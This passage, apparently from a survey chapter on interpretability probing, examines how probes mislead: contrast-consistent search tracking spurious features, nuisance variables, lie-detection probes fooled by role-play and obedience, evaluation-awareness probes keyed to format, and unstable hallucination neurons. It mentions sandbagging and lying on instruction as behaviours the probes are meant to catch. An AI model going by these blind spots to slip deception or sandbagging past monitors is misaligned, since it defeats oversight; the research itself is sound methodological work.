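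Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own calibrated answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They took such results as evidence that CCS finds what a model knows, arguing that few other features would satisfy the consistency condition.

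Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. For a probe that assigns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, yet its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe that has the same loss and answers according to that property.

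The proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that CCS will find them. For example, a linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

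In a more realistic second experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert and added a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the feature the probes found could be Alice's opinion, or merely whether the answer matches the word "positive" or "negative" earlier in the prompt. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, even though she had not yet answered the question.

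Knowledge, Alice's opinion and the choice between "Banana" and "Shed" all satisfy the consistency condition, so the condition does not identify knowledge, and something else must determine which one the probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that the probe finds the most prominent feature, partly because CCS gave similar answers to principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency.

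*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traced this preference to the second term of the loss, which pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem also found that CCS did little better than guessing on COPA, a dataset in which a model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The direction that best fitted the consistency condition separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. The next best direction predicted the intended variable, the correct answer, 70% of the time. They recognised the first direction as sentiment by reading the examples at its extremes.

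Newer methods have similar trouble. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method tested sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy. The researchers could detect this because they had labels for both. These methods are meant for questions that nobody can answer, where the failure could go unnoticed.

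Researchers could try to list every feature that satisfies the condition and pick out the one that represents knowledge. Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be few candidates. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency rules would remove "Banana" and "Shed" but not these sets of beliefs.

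### Definitions come before causal inference

Causal inference methods estimate how one variable affects another, but they too take the variables as given. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán illustrated the problem in 2016 with the question of whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change and over what period. Losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness are different interventions with different effects on survival.

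The statistician David Freedman made a related argument in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991). His example of good practice was John Snow, who went door to door in London in 1854 to find out which company supplied each household's water, and so showed that cholera spreads through water. No statistical technique could have replaced this work, because the existing data did not contain the variable that mattered.

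Researchers often skip this step when they make claims about language models. Like "truthful" in the earlier example, "helpful" has several possible definitions, such as "answers the user's request" and "answers the user's request without creating legal risk for the company", and an attention head could affect one and not the other. Researchers who study how models reason must also choose a unit, since the cause of an answer could be a token, a sentence or a whole step of the argument. The choice of variables determines which hypotheses can be stated. In the Othello case, no analysis of black, white and empty squares could have tested a hypothesis about "mine" and "yours".

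Researchers should define the target variable in a way that others can check. They can describe the property in plain language, have a language model label each text using that description, and ask people to check a sample of the labels. They should publish the description and the results of the check alongside the code. A critic who disagrees with the definition can then go through a hundred examples and propose a better definition.

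An unsupervised algorithm finds variables without anyone naming them, but people still influence which ones it finds. They choose the data, how to represent them and what structure to look for, such as statistical independence or a measure of distance. Researchers check whether these choices are reasonable by looking at the results on examples whose answers they already know. With CCS, for example, users choose the questions and the pairs of answers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even this method needs data with clear positive and negative cases. Schouten and Bloem also had to read examples before they could name the direction they had found.

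Some definitions of the target variable are better than others. People chose both sets of labels for the Othello board, but the network's activations fit one set far better. Human checking alone cannot show which definition is better, because anyone who checked a sample of Li and colleagues' labels would have found them correct.

### Testing a definition

An easy first test is whether two people who apply the labelling rule separately reach the same labels. The share of matching labels can mislead if the property is rare. Cohen's kappa, which Lin and Liu used in their audit, corrects for this:

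kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 answers as deceptive or honest and agree on 86. If each calls 50 answers deceptive, they would agree on 50 by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.72. If each calls only 10 deceptive, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is 0.22. In that case, only 3 answers are labeled deceptive by both people, and the labeling rule needs rewriting before anyone trains a probe on the labels.

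A good definition of the target variable also lets the researcher change that variable while holding everything else fixed. Farquhar and colleagues could distinguish Alice's opinion from the sentiment of a review because they assigned the opinion at random. In COPA, the right and wrong answers often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. Schouten and Bloem's method can flag such data. It gives each direction an eigenvalue that measures how well the direction separates the two versions of each example. If the pairs differ in only one property, one eigenvalue should stand out. One stood out for a set of Amazon reviews, but two did for COPA.

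Whether one variable affects the output can depend on which other variables the researcher holds fixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result. If we describe the circuit by the results of the two checks, changing the first result while holding the second fixed always changes the output. We can also describe it by the first result and a variable that already holds the final answer, and then changing the first result while holding that variable fixed never changes the output. Both descriptions contain the same information. So the question "Does the first check affect the output?" is incomplete until the researcher names the other variables.

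The property that matters is often one that nobody thought to hold fixed. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, an essay on experimental design, describes a start-up that tested changes to its sign-up pages. The team thought it was learning which content and layout users preferred. The essay's author later found that many of the largest effects came from how long the pages took to load, because changing the order of two screens could hide a delay. The essay recommends recording many quantities besides the one under study. This makes an unexpected cause easier to find, although with enough measurements some will correlate by chance.

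A researcher can check whether the model's behaviour depends on the variable, often before examining the network's internals. If every disc on an Othello board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that predicts legal moves therefore needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, but it doesn't need their colours. This argument uses only the rules of the game, so a researcher could have derived the labels "mine" and "yours" from it before training a probe.

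*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment designed to fail this test. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted a Llama model only to pick the better poem. Their method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing, because the model's ranking of poems didn't depend on whether they mentioned the sun. A probe trained with labels might still detect the word "sun" in the activations, but it would be measuring a well-defined property that the model doesn't use to rank poems.

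## How does a probe come to measure a correlated feature instead?

A probe may not measure its target variable, even if that variable is well defined. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Restaurants with good service tend to have good food, so a probe that partly detects praise for the food will also be accurate. Food sentiment is a nuisance variable in this example, a property distinct from the target variable that may be correlated with it. The probe's accuracy on similar reviews doesn't show how much its output depends on praise for the service and how much on praise for the food.

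### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates this with a short piece of algebra. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T. Another's is T + aN, where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.6, the four kinds of review get these scores:

| Review | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
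|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the second score, every review with good service gets at least 1 and every review with bad service gets at most 0.6. Both scores therefore rank every good-service review above every bad-service one and have an AUROC of 1. This holds for any a below 1, and more test data of the same kind wouldn't change it. But if a review complains about both the waiter and the soup, and we rewrite only the sentence about the soup as praise, the first score stays at 0 while the second rises to 0.6, which is 60% of the average gap between the two service classes.

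Klein uses three measures to tell such scores apart:

- Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score when an edit to the text flips only N, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes of T. A change counts as positive if it goes in the direction that the training correlation would predict. For the score T + aN, the sensitivity is simply a. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.
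- Leakage is how well the score predicts N among examples with the same T. Klein takes the distance of that AUROC from 0.5 and averages it over the two values of T. It is 0 for the score T and 0.5, the maximum, for T + aN.
- Conflict AUROC is the AUROC for T on only those examples where T and N disagree, such as good service with bad food.

Conflict AUROC doesn't detect the problem in the table, because 1 is still higher than 0.6. It becomes useful with real activations because they are noisy. The first score separates the two kinds of conflicting review by 1 and the second by only 0.4, so the same amount of noise causes more mistakes with the second.

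### Why training favours a mixture

Training will naturally give weight to a nuisance variable that raises the probe's accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the nuisance adds no accuracy at all. Their result concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An invented case with four examples shows the mechanism:

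| Example | Label | Target feature x | Nuisance feature y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 1 | 1 |
| B | positive | 3 | −1 |
| C | negative | −1 | −1 |
| D | negative | −3 | 1 |

The sign of x alone always gives the right label. A boundary at x = 0 is 1 unit away from the nearest examples, A and C. A tilted boundary at x + y = 0 also classifies all four examples correctly, but it is √2 (about 1.41) units away from each of them. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the tilted boundary, which gives both features the same weight. It would misclassify a new positive example with x = 1 and y = −2.

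In this example, y agrees with the label only half of the time, so the two are uncorrelated overall. The probe can still come to rely on y because y agrees with the label on A and C, the examples closest to the original boundary. Kumar and colleagues' condition similarly requires the nuisance features to separate the classes among the hardest examples. Balancing the dataset as a whole therefore doesn't rule out the problem.

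The theorem is relevant to ordinary probes because logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution if a flat boundary can separate the training data perfectly and training runs for long enough without a penalty on the weights. Such a boundary usually exists when each activation has thousands of numbers and there are few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "building" and "dog", to activations from the image classifier ResNet-50. Each probe was trained on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without, and every probe separated them without error.

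They then tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from correlated features. For the concept "horse", they ran a probe on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free pictures, and tested it on pictures with and without horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes were right 74% of the time, even though their training pictures never included the concept. Ordinary probes were right 81% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions). Probes for a sink and a toilet, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

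Some of this overlap may be harmless. The horse probe might respond to a picture of a cow because both animals have four legs and hooves, which are part of what makes a horse recognisable. Still, a researcher who saw only the 74% might have reported that the probe detects horses fairly well.

### The spread among equally accurate probes

Klein measured how far real probes differ in this respect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each of four combinations of target and nuisance, Klein fitted 70 standard probes by combining seven layers with several fitting methods, including logistic regression and the difference between the two classes' average activations. The nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of training examples. That rate is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

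The table shows the nuisance sensitivity of the probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning their AUROC was reliably within 0.01 of the best.

| Texts | Target variable | Nuisance variable | Best AUROC, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
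| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person ("I", "my") | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Changing only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score of some Qwen probes most of the way to the opposite class. The problem is clearer with the occupation probes, because nearly all of them had an almost perfect AUROC. Of the 70 fitted to Qwen, 65 were equivalent to the best, yet changing the subject's gender affected some of those 65 over four times as much as others.

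Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably avoid measuring a correlated feature. Klein ranked the competitive probes by AUROC and by nuisance sensitivity, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food, but +0.38 for biographies in the same model, where more accurate probes tended to be more sensitive to gender. Checking that a probe responds to the target doesn't help either. Edits that changed only the service sentiment moved the score of every near-best probe by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, while the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

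These numbers depend on the quality of the edits. Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews. The language model gpt-oss-120b swapped pronouns and first names in the biographies and rephrased parts of the product reviews, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without knowing which was the original. Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted, which were 93% of the biography pairs but 41% of the restaurant review pairs. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should change neither variable. These typically caused a shift of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap, so editing alone doesn't explain the larger effects. This comparison is weaker for the restaurant reviews, where the crowd workers rewrote much more of the text than the placebo edits did.

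One weakness is that the model that produced most of the edits was also one of the two judges. Klein tested the judges by planting errors in accepted edits, and at most 10% of the reversed opinions got past both. But two other language models checked a sample of accepted edits and marked 12% to 22% of the negation edits as faulty, often because the edit had changed the strength of the opinion. The ranking of the probes hardly depends on which edits are included, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ is more reliable than any single value in the table.

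The mixture was severe in a further dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the nuisance was whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most of the edits, but the conflict AUROC is computed without them. The most accurate probes had an ordinary AUROC of about 0.93, but their conflict AUROC was below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mention neither.

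### Decorrelated training data

Klein used the two nuisances in the product reviews, negation and first-person wording, to test where the sensitivity comes from. In natural reviews, negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. When Klein sampled the training data so that each nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Probes that took over natural associations should have shown the opposite pattern. The correlation in the probe's own training data was enough to produce the effect.

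A researcher can therefore mostly remove the effect by removing the correlation from the training data. Decorrelated data contain the four combinations of T and N in equal numbers, so N doesn't predict T. When trained on such data, the near-best probes had sensitivities between −0.08 and 0.05 for the biographies and both sets of product reviews. For service and food in Qwen, the sensitivity fell to between 0.02 and 0.28.

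In the restaurant reviews, probes remained sensitive to food even after decorrelation. Individual food edits moved the typical Qwen probe's score by about a quarter of the class gap, but some moved it up and some down, so the average was only 0.07. Klein found that the activation directions for service and food are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. If a model stores two properties along nearly the same direction, even a probe trained on perfectly balanced data will pick up some of each.

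Sometimes a researcher can't collect balanced data, for example because there are too few biographies of male nurses. Klein tested two remedies that need labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. One chooses among the fitted probes by conflict AUROC instead of ordinary AUROC. The other adds a new kind of probe to the candidates. Within each class of T, the researcher computes the average activation for each value of N, takes the difference, and removes that direction from all the activations before fitting a logistic regression. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the selected probe in Qwen, with the change in AUROC in brackets.

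| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best conflict AUROC | Best conflict AUROC, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |

The loss in accuracy is tiny compared with the gain, although a sensitivity of 0.34 to food is still high for a probe meant to measure service. Kumar and colleagues proved that erasure damages the feature the researcher wanted to keep if the removed direction comes from a probe that itself measures a mixture of features. Klein's version avoids training a probe for the nuisance feature by computing averages among examples with the same value of T.

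### Lie detectors and role-play

Klein knew the nuisance variable in advance, but researchers working on lie detectors have had to work out afterwards what their probes were responding to. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on models that play a character with false beliefs.

Von Klinski and colleagues first had to decide what counts as a lie. A common definition is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but it is unclear what a model believes while it plays a flat-earther. They instead defined a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, even if the character would agree with the statement. The default belief is the answer the model consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to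 establish it, and dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. They chose this definition of lying for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. Someone studying whether a character is sincere would need a different target variable, and might be content with a probe that follows the character's beliefs.

The dataset has 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions, such as "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?", once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. One of the researchers checked the retained questions and answers by hand.

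In these data, the label can be predicted from the system prompt, which sets the model's role. Every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", and every false one follows a description of a character. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also inserted both the true and false answers after the same character description and ran the probes again.

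Under the shared prompt, the true answer is the one that the model was less likely to give and the one that disobeys the instruction to stay in character. To see whether such properties misled the probes, the researchers built three further tests in which the true answer always has the "wrong" value of one nuisance variable:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
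- Persona belief: the prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For the question "What is 7+6?", the true answer comes as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

These are the AUROCs for a selection of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

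| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
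| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with decorrelated data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four older probes have respectable scores in the first column. With the shared prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it ranks the false answer above the true one in about two thirds of comparisons. When von Klinski and colleagues inserted the same pairs of answers after the helpful-assistant prompt, where the false answers are the ones the model wouldn't have given, the probe reached 0.991. Reading an answer the model wouldn't have given therefore can't explain the drop.

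The probes fail most consistently in the compliance column. Values of 0.03 to 0.17 are far from chance, and mean that the probes reliably scored an answer in the requested brackets as true. This makes sense because, in the usual training data, models that tell the truth are generally also doing what they should.

The researchers built the new probe from the same kind of data as the "true and false statements" probe, plus one new type of example. For example, the prompt is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the question is "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" The answer "Yes" is true but disobedient and improbable, while "No" is false but obedient and probable. Labelling such pairs by truth alone decorrelates truth from obedience and probability. With the rest of the method unchanged, adding these examples raised the AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.885 to about 0.975, even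 without the new topic of chemical symbols.

The perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive because the researchers, as they acknowledge, designed the training data with those nuisance variables in mind. The result under the shared prompt is better evidence, since the training data contain no characters, but it is weaker on Gemma 3. There the new probe averages 0.900 under the shared prompt, slightly below the 0.934 of one older probe, and scores only 0.693 when the character is a Harry Potter wizard.

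The three tests also don't account for all the failures. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.99 on the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other nuisance variables. Conversely, on Llama, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt has the worst compliance score in the table but still reaches 0.901 when true answers are out of character. Disobeying a rule about brackets may affect the activations differently from disobeying an instruction to play a role, in which case "compliance" is at least two nuisance variables.

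A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Yoo and Skapars then described the training activations by their 100 directions of greatest variation and searched for a subset that transfers. With about 14 directions, a probe whose weights still came only from the role-play data reached 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples of sandbagging, so 0.832 is an upper limit and not the result of a usable method. When a language model picked directions by reading the role-play examples at each direction's extremes, the AUROC was 0.662. The directions with the most weight in the original probe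 seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play texts.

### Recognising a test, or recognising its format

Format is a common nuisance variable because researchers often take their two classes from different sources. For example, they typically train probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, on benchmark questions and messages from real users. Because the benchmark questions are also multiple-choice, the probe can learn to detect that format instead of evaluation awareness.

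Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated test content from benchmark format by having a language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark-style questions. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in the usual way, classified 98.8% of real benchmark questions as tests, but also 94.5% of the rewritten requests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the rigid format had almost no effect. When Devbunova added rewritten requests and conversational test items to the training data, so that format no longer predicted the label, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2%.

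The second probe depends less on format, but it may not detect testing either. Devbunova's conversational "test items" were opening lines from a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues, and nothing in such a line indicates a test. The probe still classified 100% of them correctly, most likely because it detected which dataset they came from. Decorrelating one nuisance variable from the label can leave another, here the source of the text, perfectly correlated with it.

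A quick way to discover such problems is to try predicting the labels without using the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) did this for a widely used set of 400 test and deployment prompts, using a classifier based only on the counts of individual words. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated a real request. A probe may not use the same cues, but any direction related to the wording or format of a prompt will separate these classes, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

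The wording of the prompts can also decide the conclusion. Some studies compute a direction by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them in all 36 ways around identical tasks, and scored the resulting directions on four sizes of Qwen2.5. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models is a small sample, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within the range that Noël produced by changing the wording.

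### Sparse probes and correlated neurons

Neurons inside the model can be correlated with each other, just as properties of the text can. This makes it harder to show with a probe that particular neurons are responsible for a behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict reliably when it will hallucinate, or state something plausible but false.

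Researchers find small sets of neurons with sparse probes. A sparse probe is a logistic regression with an added L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. If two neurons always have the same activation and the best prediction requires a combined weight of 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all make the same predictions and incur a penalty of 2, so neither the data nor the penalty favours one over another. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, would be 4, 2 and 4, and would favour equal weights. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but if two are nearly alike, the L1 penalty tends to keep the one that happens to predict slightly better in the sample and discard the other, and a new sample can reverse the choice.

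Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons of the relevant type. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only questions that it answered correctly every time or never. Sparse probes trained on three question sets again found a few neurons that predict hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on web searches. The identity of the neurons was much less certain:

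- Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected.
- Refitting the probe on resampled data changed the selection. On average, two selections shared 45% to 69% of all the neurons that appeared in either.
- Probes with an L2 penalty ranked different neurons at the top. Only 3 of the 22 were among their highest-weighted ones.

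No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Yet a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions, so probes can use different neurons to read much the same signal. Cavus and colleagues accept the claim that a few neurons are enough to detect hallucination, but reject the claim that hallucination happens in these particular neurons.

They also report that switching off the nine neurons from the trivia set lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, which they take as evidence of a causal role. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not depend on which neurons were chosen. The choice of questions also leaves a nuisance variable uncontrolled. The model either always or never knew the answer to each question, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would predict the label without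 being connected to making things up.

### Which nuisance variables to test

A researcher can look for nuisance variables before collecting any activations, by asking how the two classes were produced. Classes from different sources may differ in format, length or topic, and classes produced by different instructions may differ in obedience or likelihood. A word-counting classifier like Noël's can then reveal cues the researcher missed. The next step is to include every combination of the target and each plausible nuisance in the data, and to report results separately for the cases where they disagree, because those cases show which of the two the probe measures. In Klein's setup, nuisance and target agree 90% of the time, so a probe can get many of the disagreeing cases wrong and still have a high overall score.

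Subtracting a nuisance's contribution afterwards may not make up for flawed data. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried this for benchmark contamination, the question of whether a model saw test items during training. A probe compares activations on the suspected items with activations on reference items that the model can't have seen, and it will use any difference in the texts to separate them. Braun estimated how much of the separation came from such differences and subtracted it. Across other random splits of the data, the estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation it was meant to be compared with. Accounting for this raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to an inconclusive 0.0745. Braun's main requirement is therefore that, if there is no contamination, someone who sees only the texts should be unable to tell the two sets apart.

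A probe used only for monitoring can rely partly on a correlated feature without harm, as long as the correlation also holds in the traffic it monitors. That assumption is risky for a lie detector, because a model that lies on someone's instructions is being obedient, and the older probes classified obedient answers as true.

A probe that passes a test for one nuisance variable may still track another, as the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 shows. A claim about a probe should therefore name the variables it was tested against. For example, a critic can check the claim "This score tracks service sentiment and changes by less than 5% of the class gap when only the food sentiment changes", and can extend the test by editing the prices.

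## Does the model use what an accurate probe reads?

Suppose a probe predicts with 97% accuracy whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and no correlated feature of the kind described above explains the result. There are still three possibilities:

- The probe learned the task itself. The activations only identify the word, and the probe memorised from its training labels that "store" is a noun.
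- The activations carry the part of speech, but no later layer uses it.
- The model uses the part of speech to produce its output.

### Random labels

Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, even if the activations lack the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

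selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help.

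Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can identify words more easily there.

A control task should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC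 in one model and 0.26 in another.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with the logic of control tasks. They put the question into GPT-2's prompt and had the model output the tag, instead of training a separate classifier. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the prompt. They also ran every probe on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

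| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Always the commonest tag | 12.6% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. But on the network with random weights, it learned almost nothing beyond the most common tag, which suggests that the prefix contributes little by itself. Control-task accuracy also fell sharply for all three probes on that network. Control tasks assume that activations cannot contain random labels, so any accuracy must come from the probe and shouldn't depend on the network. But a trained network makes words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise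 their tags.

Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself, but it doesn't prove it. The random network isn't a neutral baseline for prompting either, because the prefix acts through the network's own layers. As Li, Cotterell and Sachan note, random weights may prevent the prefix from learning anything.

### Random networks

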